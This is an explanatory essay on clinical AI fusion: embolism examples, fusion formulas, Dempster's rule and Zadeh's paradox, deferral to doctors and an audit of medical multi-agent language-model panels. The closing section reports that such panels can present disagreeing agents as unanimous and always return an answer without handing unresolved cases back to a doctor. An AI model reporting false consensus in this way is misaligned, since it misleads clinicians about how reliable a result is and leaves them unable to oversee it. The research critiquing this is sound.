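# When clinical AI models contradict each other: returning a case to a doctor instead of reporting a combined result

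## What a clinical fusion model does and what counts as a conflict

Clinical decision-support systems are programs that take in patient data and return something a clinician can act on, such as the probability of a disease, a warning or a suggested diagnosis. Many contain more than one model. One model may work on a scan, another on blood results and a third on the written record. A fusion model then combines their outputs into one result. A predictor is any model, test or module whose output goes into the fusion model.

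Combining kinds of data is useful because a patient's clinical data can change what an image suggests. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a shadow on a chest X-ray. It suggests pneumonia in a patient with fever and a raised white cell count, but in a patient with neither it may be a collapsed lung, fluid or cancer. The paper reviewed 17 studies and found that fusion models generally outperformed models restricted to one kind of data.

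Sometimes the predictors contradict each other, but the fusion model normally still returns a single result. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a person who sees only that result cannot tell whether the predictors agreed.

### One patient, three predictors

Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, makes a convenient example because doctors diagnose it from several kinds of evidence. At Stanford, Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks for leveraging CT imaging*, built one model for CT scans of the lung arteries and another for the patient's record over the previous twelve months, including laboratory tests, vital signs, diagnosis codes and medication. They tried seven ways of joining the two kinds of data, and the best was among the simplest: average the two models'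 outputs. On 190 test scans the average had an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.911 for the record model and 0.791 for the scan model. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.)

Suppose a similar system has separate models for the scan, the laboratory tests and the rest of the record, and the patient is a 67-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness. The scan model returns a 0.92 probability of embolism. The laboratory model, which relies mainly on a normal D-dimer (a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot), returns 0.06. The record model returns 0.40. The fusion model averages the three and reports 0.46.

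Whether 0.46 means yes or no depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which the system treats a patient as having the disease. Huang and colleagues first set their threshold to balance missed clots against false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 raised the share of clots detected from 87.3% to 97.2% but caused more false alarms. The system would report an embolism for this woman at a threshold of 0.35 but not at 0.5. The scan model and the laboratory model disagree about her, and the answer that reaches her chart depends on a threshold somebody chose with other patients in mind.

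Averaging also assumes that 0.92 from one model and 0.06 from another are on the same scale. Calibration makes the scores comparable. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns 0.30, about 30 in 100 have the condition. Training alone does not guarantee calibration. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) trained one model on vital signs and another on clinical notes to predict death in hospital among intensive care patients. The notes model was overconfident at high scores until they fitted a correction.

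Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, also affects how often a model's positive results are right. In the Stanford test set, 58% of scans showed an embolism because the researchers deliberately oversampled positive cases. The share is lower in ordinary practice. *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism* reports a clot in 16.3% of 405 scans, and *Diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary embolism* cites a yield of about 10%. The Stanford fusion model detected 87.3% of clots and correctly cleared 90.2% of patients without one, so 92% of its positive results in the test set were right. If both rates held where 10% of patients have a clot, then among 1,000 patients the model would flag 87 of the 100 with a clot and 88 of the 900 without one, so half of its positive results would be wrong. Two models can therefore disagree about a patient simply because they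 were tuned at different prevalences.

### Early, joint and late fusion

Whether a conflict can be detected depends on the stage at which the system combines its sources. In early fusion, developers put the features from every source into one list and train a single model on it. In joint fusion, which some authors call intermediate fusion, a separate neural network turns each kind of data into an internal numerical representation, a final network combines these representations, and developers train all the networks together. In late fusion, separate models each produce a prediction, and the fusion model combines the predictions by averaging, by voting or with a further trained model. The three-predictor embolism system uses late fusion.

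*Multimodal data for predictive medicine* (Boie, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between joint and late fusion in intensive care. Joint fusion can learn that an abnormal laboratory value, an odd blood pressure pattern and a remark in the notes matter only together. Late fusion cannot learn such combinations, but it keeps working when one input is missing, and engineers can replace one model without changing the others.

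Another advantage of late fusion is that it produces separate outputs to compare. An early or joint model does not produce separate scan and laboratory results. Mishra and colleagues note that developers have to elicit these separately, and that jointly trained networks often rely on whichever input is easier to learn from. *EnTrust* (2026) tries to build this comparison into a model for medical images. It divides the model's internal features into those shared by all image types, those specific to one type, and those that mark where types conflict, and uses this division to estimate uncertainty for each pixel.

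### Kinds of conflict

Predictors conflict when their outputs for the same patient and the same question cannot all be right. The simplest conflict is between mutually exclusive diagnoses, as when one model classifies a growth on the vocal cord as benign and another classifies it as malignant. Different diagnoses don't always conflict. If one model returns pneumonia and another returns embolism, both may be right, because a patient can have both conditions at once.

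Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.06 need not contradict each other, since the first may be the correct risk of a clot given the scan alone and the second the correct risk given the blood tests alone. They conflict once a threshold turns the first into a yes and the second into a no, because the woman either has a clot or does not.

Bakumenko and colleagues define conflict in this way, with a threshold of 0.5. Their two models' predictions fell on opposite sides of it in 394 of 2,448 intensive care stays (16.1%). The fusion model gave those patients an average risk of 0.311, close to the group's actual death rate of 27.9%. In 360 of the 394 conflicts, the notes model gave the higher risk. Before correction, that model's probabilities were too high in general, so some of these conflicts probably came from poor calibration rather than from anything in the patients.

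Tools for the same task can contradict each other just as badly. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of seven commercial programs that detect lung cancer on chest X-rays. The least sensitive program found 20.8% of cancers and the most sensitive found 77.8%. If both were tested on the same cancers, they disagreed on at least 57% of them.

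Other predictors estimate how much a treatment would help or harm, and a conflict between them can be about the direction of the effect or its size. *DoAtlas-1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines these conflicts exactly. Its system compiles effect estimates from published studies and makes no predictions for individual patients, but the definitions also apply to models that do. Each estimate has a confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, and the system converts ratios to a logarithmic scale so that zero always means no effect.

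- A directional conflict exists when one interval lies wholly above zero and another wholly below it.
- An interval conflict exists when two intervals do not overlap, even if both lie on the same side of zero. Every directional conflict is therefore an interval conflict as well.
- A heterogeneity conflict concerns a whole group of estimates. The software takes their weighted mean, computes the weighted average of the squared distances from it, D = Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄)², and flags the group if D reaches a preset limit. Widely scattered estimates can trigger the flag even when every pair of intervals overlaps.

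Li and colleagues sorted 1,445 estimates from 754 studies into 1,110 groups of comparable estimates. They found conflicts in 42 groups (3.8%). Of these, 34 had interval conflicts and 14 had heterogeneity conflicts, with some having both, and none had a directional conflict. Most of the 1,110 groups contain only one estimate, so they cannot have a conflict. The totals imply that at most 335 groups contain two or more estimates, so at least one in eight of the groups where a conflict was possible had one.

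All of these definitions treat conflict as either present or absent. Some fusion formulas instead use a degree of conflict, κ, which ranges from 0 to 1.

### Conflict and ignorance

A predictor with no useful evidence about a patient does not contradict the others. *Multidetector Computed Tomography for Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (2006), the report of a large study of CT for embolism, distinguishes missing evidence from conflict. In 87 of 824 patients, the images of the lung arteries or of the veins were too poor to give an answer. Where the images were readable but conflicted with the doctor's estimate of how likely a clot was, the report classes the scan as nondiagnostic and recommends further tests. *Real-Time AI-Based Assessment of Glottic Lesions During Flexible Laryngoscopy* makes a similar distinction. Across 109 examinations, the AI tool returned "uncertain" in six and a definite answer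 that conflicted with the experts' in four.

Many tools have no "uncertain" output, so missing information can look like conflict. A calibrated model with no informative input returns the prevalence rather than 0.5, so if 10% of patients have a clot, it returns 0.10. Almost any threshold would count this as a contradiction of the scan model's 0.92, even though the 0.10 adds no information about the patient. This is a realistic risk, because only about three in ten of the Stanford patients had taken a D-dimer test. A fusion model that receives 0.10 from a laboratory model also needs an input showing whether that number was based on a blood result.

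### Checks that reconcile apparent conflicts

Checking what the outputs refer to resolves many apparent conflicts, because the predictors may be estimating different things. Hardner (2026), writing in the trade press, describes radiology departments with several AI tools that each define "urgent" differently, so an urgent flag from one tool and none from another do not necessarily conflict.

DoAtlas-1 shows how easily this kind of mismatch gets past software designed to prevent it. The system compares two estimates only if they match on population, type of comparison, outcome, time horizon and family of measure. Yet it flagged a conflict between two estimates for abrocitinib, an eczema drug. In one, the response rate was 22 percentage points higher than with placebo, and in the other it was 3.5 points lower than with dupilumab, a competing drug. Both estimates come from the same trial, and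 both can be true. Li and colleagues describe ten mismatches in detail, and in at least nine of them both estimates come from a single publication.

Predictors may also describe the patient at different times. If the woman's blood sample dates from the day before her breathlessness began, a normal D-dimer is compatible with a clot on today's scan. Recorded times also need checking. The problems Boie and colleagues list include miscalibrated clocks, daylight-saving changes and diagnoses that staff enter only at the end of the stay.

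Poor input also causes conflicts. Boie and colleagues mention heights entered in metres when the software requires centimetres, and sensors that have slipped or come loose. A scan that is good enough for its original purpose can also be poor for another. *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up* covers clots that radiologists reported on CT scans done for other reasons. A quarter of these patients then had a dedicated scan, which showed that 46% of their original findings were false positives. The findings in this group were less certain to begin with, so the figure probably overstates the error rate for incidental findings in general.

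A predictor may also be used outside the population it was built for. Huang et al. and Bakumenko et al. each developed and tested their systems on data from one centre, and both call for validation elsewhere. If a patient clearly differs from the people in a model's training data, the model's output is weak grounds for declaring a conflict.

When the outputs pass all these checks, knowing which one is more reliable may still resolve the conflict. *Conflicting results between V/Q SPECT and angioscan in pulmonary embolism* describes 19 patients for whom a nuclear-medicine scan and a CT scan of the lung arteries disagreed. Clinicians followed the CT result. Of the 16 patients with a positive nuclear scan and a negative CT, one received a final diagnosis of embolism, as did all three patients with the reverse pattern. Because the final diagnosis relied on the CT, the study is better evidence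 of how doctors resolve such conflicts than of whether they are right. In *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism*, however, radiologists reported a clot in two patients with a normal D-dimer, and an expert panel judged both CT scans to be false positives. The invented woman has the same pattern of results, but two cases are too few to support a general rule.

A conflict is irreconcilable when the system cannot settle which output is right from anything available to it (scope, timing, data quality, known reliability). This definition is relative to the system, so a doctor who can repeat the blood test, or ask the woman when the breathlessness started, may resolve such a conflict in minutes.

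### Propagating and deferring

Propagating a result means passing it on to a chart, an alert, an order or another model as if it were settled. AI results on embolism can already feed into later steps in care. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, a study protocol, lists ordering radiologists' worklists among the uses of embolism software, and *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* reports one health system's experience with an AI-guided specialist team.

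Suppose the woman's combined result of 0.46 goes to a worklist program that moves every scan above 0.5 to the front of the queue. The program receives only that number, not the scan model's 0.92, so her scan waits just as it would if all three predictors had returned 0.46.

A system defers when it withholds the combined result and returns the case to a clinician to decide. Adding a warning label is not deferral. Bakumenko and colleagues' system marks a case as "conflict" and shows how far each model raised or lowered the risk estimate, but it still reports the estimate, and any program that reads only that number will pass it on without the warning. Deferral takes clinicians' time, so a system also needs a threshold for when to defer.

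### Conflict with a doctor

When models contradict each other, the system has all their outputs and can detect the contradiction before anyone has acted on it. The doctor who receives the case has not yet taken a side. But when a model contradicts a doctor, returning the case to that doctor only gives it to someone who is already part of the disagreement.

We also can't assume that either the AI or the radiologist is usually right when they disagree. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found that the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and the reviewing radiologist agreed with the original report in all but two. The reviewer's being a radiologist too may have favored the reports. By contrast, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, from Singapore, found that the AI was right in 67% of the readings where it disagreed with junior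 residents and 55% of those where it disagreed with consultants.

One kind of conflict can become the other. In the 2006 embolism study, scans conflicted with doctors' estimates of clinical probability. If a hospital has a record model produce that estimate instead, the same conflict occurs inside the fusion model, and no doctor learns of it unless the system reports it.

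## How fusion formulas treat contradictory outputs

Late fusion needs a formula to turn several outputs into one result. The common choices are majority vote, averaging, multiplying probabilities and Dempster's rule. These formulas can return opposite answers from the same contradictory inputs.

### Voting and averaging

In a majority vote, each predictor contributes one answer and the fusion model returns the most common one. For the woman with sudden breathlessness, the scan, laboratory and record models returned 0.92, 0.06 and 0.40 for embolism. With a threshold of 0.5, the vote is two to one against embolism, and the scan model's 0.92 counts no more than 0.51 would. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 turns the record model's 0.40 into a yes, which makes the vote two to one for embolism.

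Majority voting can improve accuracy on average. If three predictors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The gain shrinks if the predictors tend to fail on the same patients, and high average accuracy doesn't show whether the majority is right about a particular patient.

Averaging takes into account how confident each model is, which voting ignores. The formula is p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights w add up to 1 and are often equal. The result always lies between the lowest and highest inputs, so a contradiction pulls it toward the middle. For the same reason, agreement doesn't strengthen the result. If three independent tests each put the probability of a clot at 0.8, the average is still 0.8, although three independent signs of a clot are better evidence than one.

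### Multiplying probabilities

The product rule does let evidence accumulate. For each diagnosis k it computes

P(k) ∝ π(k) × ∏ [pᵢ(k) / π(k)]

where π(k) is the prevalence of the diagnosis and pᵢ(k) is the probability from predictor i, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing by the prevalence prevents the formula from counting it once per predictor. With only two outcomes, adding log-odds does the same job. If L = ln[p / (1 − p)] and L₀ is the log-odds of the prevalence, the combined value is L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀). This is the correct answer by Bayes' theorem if every predictor is calibrated and if, among patients with the same diagnosis, the predictors' evidence is independent.

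Contradictory outputs cancel under this rule. At a prevalence of 50%, outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 combine to 0.5, the same result as two predictors with no information would give.

The combined result depends heavily on prevalence. The woman's same three outputs combine to 0.33 if half of all patients have a clot, to 0.20 at the Stanford test set's prevalence of 58%, and to 0.98 at the 10% more typical of ordinary practice. At 10%, the record model's 0.40 is four times the usual risk and so counts as evidence for a clot, while the laboratory model's 0.06 is only slightly below the usual risk. A developer who leaves out the prevalence term in effect assumes that all diagnoses are equally common. If the true prevalence is 10%, that assumption lowers this patient's result from 0.98 to 0.33.

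### Dempster's rule

Evidence theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster, lets a predictor assign belief to sets of diagnoses as well as to single ones. A scan model might assign 0.6 to "embolism", 0.3 to "embolism or pneumonia", and the remaining 0.1 to the full list of possibilities, which means "unknown". These amounts are called masses and add up to 1.

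To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second. Each product goes to whatever diagnoses the two sets have in common. If the sets have none in common, the product counts toward the degree of conflict:

κ = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all pairs B and C with no diagnosis in common

The rule then discards the conflict and divides what remains by 1 − κ, so that the masses again add up to 1:

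m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all pairs whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − κ)

If κ = 1, nothing remains to divide and the rule gives no result.

Evidence theory handles missing information well. Suppose the woman never had a D-dimer test, so the laboratory model returns only the prevalence, 0.10. Averaging that with the scan model's 0.92 gives 0.51. In evidence theory, the laboratory model can put all its mass on "unknown", and Dempster's rule then leaves the scan model's 0.92 unchanged. The rule also gives the same result whatever order the sources arrive in, which suits software that receives results one at a time. In *Evidential Machine Learning*, Denœux (2026) presents it as the standard way to pool evidence in networks that outline tumours on scans.

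When every source puts all its mass on single diagnoses, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as the product rule with equal prevalences. For the scan and laboratory models, κ is 0.87 and the combined probability of a clot is 0.42.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, published in 1979. Two doctors examine the same patient and agree that the cause is meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour, and that only one of these can be right. The first doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and tumour 0.01. Multiplying their masses gives four products:

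- meningitis and concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, a conflict
- meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, a conflict
- tumour and concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, a conflict
- tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the only agreement

Suppose one doctor assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, and another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The products of their conflicting probabilities add up to κ = 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 and returns tumour with a probability of 1, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. Averaging gives meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495 and tumour 0.01, which doesn't settle the diagnosis but keeps the doctors' preferred diagnoses as the two leading candidates.

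The result does not depend on how small a probability the doctors give to tumour. Dezert and Smarandache show in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* that if each doctor had given tumour one chance in a million, the rule would still return it with certainty. They add that no rational surgeon would operate on the basis of such a result.

Defenders of the rule attribute its odd result to the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right, the tumour is the only diagnosis left, so the rule's answer is correct. Rolf Haenni made this argument in 2005. According to the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, Haenni showed that the result comes more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from a failure of the rule. The tutorial remodels the two reports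 as a small network and gets a realistic answer from the same rule.

Replacing the zeros is an easy way to test this reply. Give the first doctor 0.989 for meningitis, 0.001 for concussion and 0.01 for tumour, and the second the mirror image. The products are then 0.000989, 0.000989 and 0.0001, and after rescaling the tumour has a probability of about 5% and the other two about 48% each. Other small values give other answers:

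| Value in place of each zero | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.9999 |
| 0.00001 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.9997 |
| 0.001 | 48% | 48% | 5% | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.980 |

The reply is right that the zeros produce the certainty, but this only partly defends the rule. Even without zeros, the tumour's combined probability rises from 5% to 83% as the doctors' smallest figure drops from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Nobody can estimate the chance of a concussion that finely from one examination, and a model would need an enormous number of patients to show that its outputs are calibrated at that level. A product-based fusion model therefore needs a minimum input value, and the choice of that minimum partly determines the result.

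Dezert and Smarandache reject the reply. In *DSmT*, a survey of their own rival theory, they argue that Haenni solved a modified example instead of the original. They also accuse Haenni of treating a doctor's subjective zero as an objective one. The second point is stronger, because a zero may mean that a test has excluded a diagnosis or that the doctor never considered it, and the formula rules out the diagnosis in both cases.

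### The proposed repairs

Most of the alternatives to Dempster's rule start from the same products and differ in what they do with the conflict. Applied to Zadeh's figures, they give the following results:

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Belief on no single diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |
| Product rule, Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
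| Dempster's rule after a 20% discount | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.111 on "unknown" |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "conflict" |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "unknown" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on pairs that include tumour |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | none |

Discounting changes the inputs but still combines them with Dempster's rule. If β is the degree of belief that a source is reliable, the developer multiplies all its masses by β and adds the remaining 1 − β to "unknown". A discount of only 1% lowers the combined belief in a tumour from 100% to 1.5%. Haenni used 20%, and Dezert and Smarandache ask why not 15% or 22%. The choice hardly matters in this example, since meningitis and concussion each come out at 45% with a 15% discount and 43% with a 22% discount. Dezert and Smarandache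 also object that two sources can disagree without either being unreliable. For example, one professor may call a student very good, thinking of mathematics, while another calls the same student very bad, thinking of English. But those professors are answering different questions, and a check of scope should catch that before the system combines their answers.

A source may also be reliable about some diagnoses and not others. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning*, give the example of a cardiologist who assigns a mass of 0.7 to heart disease, 0.2 to lung disease and 0.1 to "unknown". The cardiologist is fully reliable when the patient has heart disease but only 60% reliable when the patient has lung disease. Discounting lowers the mass on heart disease to 0.42, because the cardiologist might mistake a lung patient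 for a heart patient. The mass on lung disease stays at 0.2, because the cardiologist doesn't mistake heart patients for lung patients. The mass on "unknown" rises to 0.38.

Their software learns such coefficients from training data and then applies Dempster's rule. In lymphoma results that Denœux, a co-author, presented in 2026, the learned reliability was 0.996 for PET scans and 0.975 for CT scans. The method's Dice score, which measures how well the software's outline overlaps with an expert's (1 is a perfect match), was 0.811, compared with 0.770 for a standard network and 0.805 for an evidence-theory network without the learned discounts. The discounts therefore account for little of the gain. The coefficients also describe each type of scan over a whole set of patients, so if a usually reliable scan is wrong about one patient, the software still gives it a high weight.

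Philippe Smets's rule omits the division by 1 − κ, so the conflict stays in the output as a mass on the empty set. Smets interprets this mass as a sign that the truth may lie outside the list, which is often reasonable in medicine, where the patient may have a disease the system was not programmed to consider. But further evidence can never reduce this mass. Dezert and Smarandache give a sequence in which two sources produce a conflict of 0.72 and a third raises it to 1, after which no further evidence can change the result. Dempster's rule also breaks down at that step. Since κ tends to grow as sources are added, a long-running system could well reach this state.

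Ronald Yager's rule assigns the conflicting mass to "unknown". For Zadeh's patient the output is 0.9999 "unknown", which amounts to giving no diagnosis. For the woman's scan and laboratory models it is 0.055 for a clot, 0.075 against and 0.87 "unknown". Of all these formulas, Yager's comes closest to deferral, but only if the next program can accept "unknown" as an answer. Many programs need a single probability, and a common way to get one is to divide the "unknown" mass equally among the diagnoses. Here that gives 0.055 + 0.435 = 0.49 for a clot, which is the plain average of the two models' probabilities, 0.92 and 0.06. With two outcomes and two models that put nothing on "unknown" themselves, Yager's rule followed by an equal split always gives the plain average, and the "unknown" result is lost.

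Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that when two sources conflict, at least one of them is right. Their rule moves each conflicting product to the pair of diagnoses that produced it. Zadeh's patient gets 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", which is the most useful output in the table for a doctor because it shows which two diagnoses the next test should distinguish. Dezert and Smarandache's hybrid rule gives the same result here, and they defend it because it points to a better examination for those two conditions instead of to surgery. If only two outcomes are possible, "one or the other" is the same as "unknown", so Dubois and Prade's rule has no advantage over Yager's for the embolism question. It also misleads if both sources are wrong.

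Proportional redistribution, another proposal of Dezert and Smarandache's, divides each conflicting product between the two diagnoses involved, in proportion to the masses that the sources gave them. For two sources the formula is

m(X) = m₁₂(X) + Σ [ m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ]

where m₁₂(X) is the agreement on X before any division and the sum runs over every Y incompatible with X. Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, recommend it as a better way to combine highly conflicting sources, and observe that on Zadeh's example it behaves much like an average. The same is true of the embolism case, where it gives 0.485 and the average of the two models is 0.49. It removes the absurd tumour, then, but it also hides the contradiction just as averaging does.

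The dispute over these rules is partly about what a fusion formula is for. Florea and colleagues summarise the defence of Dempster's rule as the claim that it gives valid results if its conditions hold and the problem is well modelled. They answer that the conditions are too hard to meet in practice and that nobody knows in advance whether sources will conflict. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* similarly argues that the rule suits only certain situations, which still need identifying. Much of this criticism comes from people proposing rival rules, but the arithmetic is easy to check and correct.

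*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) proposes replacing the whole framework with possibility theory, which gives each diagnosis an upper and a lower bound instead of one number. The paper's combination formula doesn't support its conclusion. The formula takes the lower of the two doctors' possibilities for each diagnosis, which would make meningitis and concussion impossible and leave the tumour ranked first again, but the printed result shows meningitis and concussion as fully possible. The paper's practical advice, to show κ to the user as a warning instead of removing it through normalisation, is sound and doesn't depend on the formula.

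### Why κ alone is an unsafe trigger

If a high κ indicates a problem, a system could return the case to a doctor whenever κ passes some limit. Dezert and Smarandache object that any such limit is arbitrary, and ask whether it makes sense to reject a result at 0.7001 and accept one at 0.6999. Every threshold in medicine has that defect, so the objection isn't decisive. A more serious problem is that Dempster's rule can discard a source's opinion even when κ is low, and the limit wouldn't catch those cases.

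Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, construct an example with adjustable numbers to show this. Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, restate it with named diagnoses:

| Belief in | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | a | 0 | a |
| Tumour or concussion | 1 − a | b₁ | 1 − a |
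| Meningitis | 0 | 1 − b₁ − b₂ | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | b₂ | 0 |

All of doctor 1's belief contradicts meningitis, so κ equals the belief doctor 2 assigns to meningitis, 1 − b₁ − b₂. Doctor 2's remaining belief, b₁ + b₂, is compatible with everything doctor 1 believes. Before division, the result for tumour is a(b₁ + b₂), and dividing by 1 − κ, which is also b₁ + b₂, gives a. The same happens to "tumour or concussion", so the output is doctor 1's opinion whatever values b₁ and b₂ take.

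If a is 0.7, b₁ is 0.6 and b₂ is 0.3, doctor 2 puts 0.1 on meningitis. κ is then 0.1, too low for any plausible limit on κ to block the result. The combined output is 0.7 for tumour, 0.3 for "tumour or concussion" and 0 for meningitis. Meningitis can kill within a day, so a 10% suspicion of it is a reason to investigate. If doctor 2 had put 0.9 on meningitis, κ would have been 0.9, but the output would have been the same.

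Tchamova and Dezert reject one defence of this result. It holds that if doctor 1 has truly excluded meningitis, doctor 2's report leaves only a tumour or a concussion, which adds nothing to what doctor 1 already believes. They answer that doctor 1's exclusion rests on partial knowledge, and that the defence treats one of two equally reliable doctors as infallible. The cause is again a zero in the inputs, but here a small discount doesn't fix the result. Discounting doctor 1 by 1% puts only 0.1% of belief on meningitis, and discounting by 20% puts about 2% there. Yager's rule would have moved the conflicting 0.1 to "unknown", where meningitis remains possible.

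κ also fails in the other direction, because it can be high when two sources agree perfectly. If two models each return 0.5 for a clot, κ is 0.5. If two models each spread their belief evenly over the same ten diagnoses, κ is 0.9, although their outputs are identical. These pairs are uncertain, which may be a good reason to call a doctor, but they don't contradict each other. A system with its limit at 0.7 would defer the ten-diagnosis case and propagate the one in which the suspicion of meningitis disappeared. Comparing the combined result with each input is a more direct check: it can catch any diagnosis that one source took seriously and the result has dropped.

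### Flagging when either model flags

All these formulas estimate what is true of the patient. When a missed case is much more harmful than a false alarm, a fusion model can instead resolve a contradiction by weighing the harm of each error. An either-flags rule raises an alert if at least one model does, so it acts on the highest output. A both-flag rule raises one only if every model does, so it acts on the lowest. The either-flags rule catches at least as many cases as any single model but raises more false alarms, while the both-flag rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases.

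Which rule makes sense depends on what the alert triggers. The either-flags rule is reasonable if the alert only moves the woman's scan up the radiologist's queue, where a false alarm means a short wait for other patients, but not if it triggers a clot-dissolving drug that can cause serious bleeding. Weighing the harms of each error can even remove the conflict between the models. If a missed case is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. All three models give the woman a probability above 0.05, including the laboratory model at 0.06, so they agree on moving her scan up the queue.

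In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both rules on 2,000 text messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians read every message without seeing the AI outputs and identified 165 that described a hazard, such as a cardiac or psychiatric emergency. The language models had instructions to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. Sensitivity is the share of hazards a rule caught, and specificity is the share of harmless messages it did not flag.

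| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Either flags | 29.7% | 86.9% |
| Both flag | 1.8% | 99.6% |

The either-flags rule caught no more hazards than Claude did alone. Gemini flagged only 13 messages, and Claude had flagged nearly all of them too, which makes this a weak test of the rule. The study also included GPT-5.5, which caught 32.1% of hazards. Basu and colleagues report that Claude and GPT-5.5 both flagged 23.6% of hazards, so at least one of them flagged 38%. If their misses had been independent, at least one would have flagged 52%. An either-flags rule helps only when the models miss different hazards, and these two mostly missed the same ones.

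None of the 217 voting and averaging combinations that the team tried reached 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and neither did any of the 156 two-stage rules that required both stages to flag a message. The most balanced combination was a vote among 13 tools that raised an alert if at least three flagged a message, with a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

Lowering the threshold to two flags, and sending every such message to a clinician, raised sensitivity to 93.9%. But clinicians would then read 1,756 of the 2,000 messages (87.8%), and a random selection of that size would catch about 88% of the hazards. One simple word-based classifier did about as well as the 13 tools together, catching 97% of hazards while flagging 91% of messages. The two-flag scheme would leave 244 messages unread because at most one tool flagged them, and 10 of those described a hazard.

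## How panels of language models treat disagreement

A fusion formula combines numbers, but predictors can also be language models that produce written answers. Developers call a panel of these models a medical multi-agent system. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, for example to answer as a cardiologist. In most designs, the fusion model is another language model that takes the agents' answers as input and writes the joint answer.

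Written opinions have an advantage over bare probabilities because they contain reasons. For the woman with sudden breathlessness, a model given both "normal D-dimer, sample taken yesterday" and "clot on today's scan" could infer that the two findings are compatible. But a written summary can also hide a contradiction better than an average does, because it can describe the agents as agreeing when they do not.

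### From first opinions to a joint answer

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six panel designs. Two of them, ColaCare and MedAgents, work in roughly the same way:

1. The system gives each agent a medical specialty.
2. Each agent reads the case and gives an answer with reasons.
3. A coordinating model merges these opinions into one report.
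4. The agents read the report and state whether they agree with it. If they do not all agree, the panel runs another round, up to a fixed limit.
5. A decision model gives the final answer.

The other four designs change some of these steps. In MAC, the agents have no specialties and a supervisor model judges whether they agree. ReConcile has no coordinating model, so the agents read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote, with more confident votes given more weight. HealthcareAgent has safety reviewers check one preliminary opinion. MDAgents sends easy questions to a single model and the hardest ones to a series of teams. All six designs end with an answer, and none returns the case to a doctor, even if the agents still disagree after the last round.

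A contradiction can disappear at any of these steps, starting with the choice of roles. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited agents for radiology, internal medicine and surgery but not pathology, the specialty that reads such slides. Any objection a pathologist would have raised was therefore missing from the discussion. The roles also add less variety than their names suggest. Zhu and colleagues ran every agent in a panel on the same language model, so the "radiologist" and the "surgeon" differed only in their instructions.

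Later agents can adopt an error from the first opinions. On one pathology question, an agent chose the right answer but described the specimen label in the picture as a surgical clamp and the scene as an operation. Later agents built on that description, and the panel finally agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

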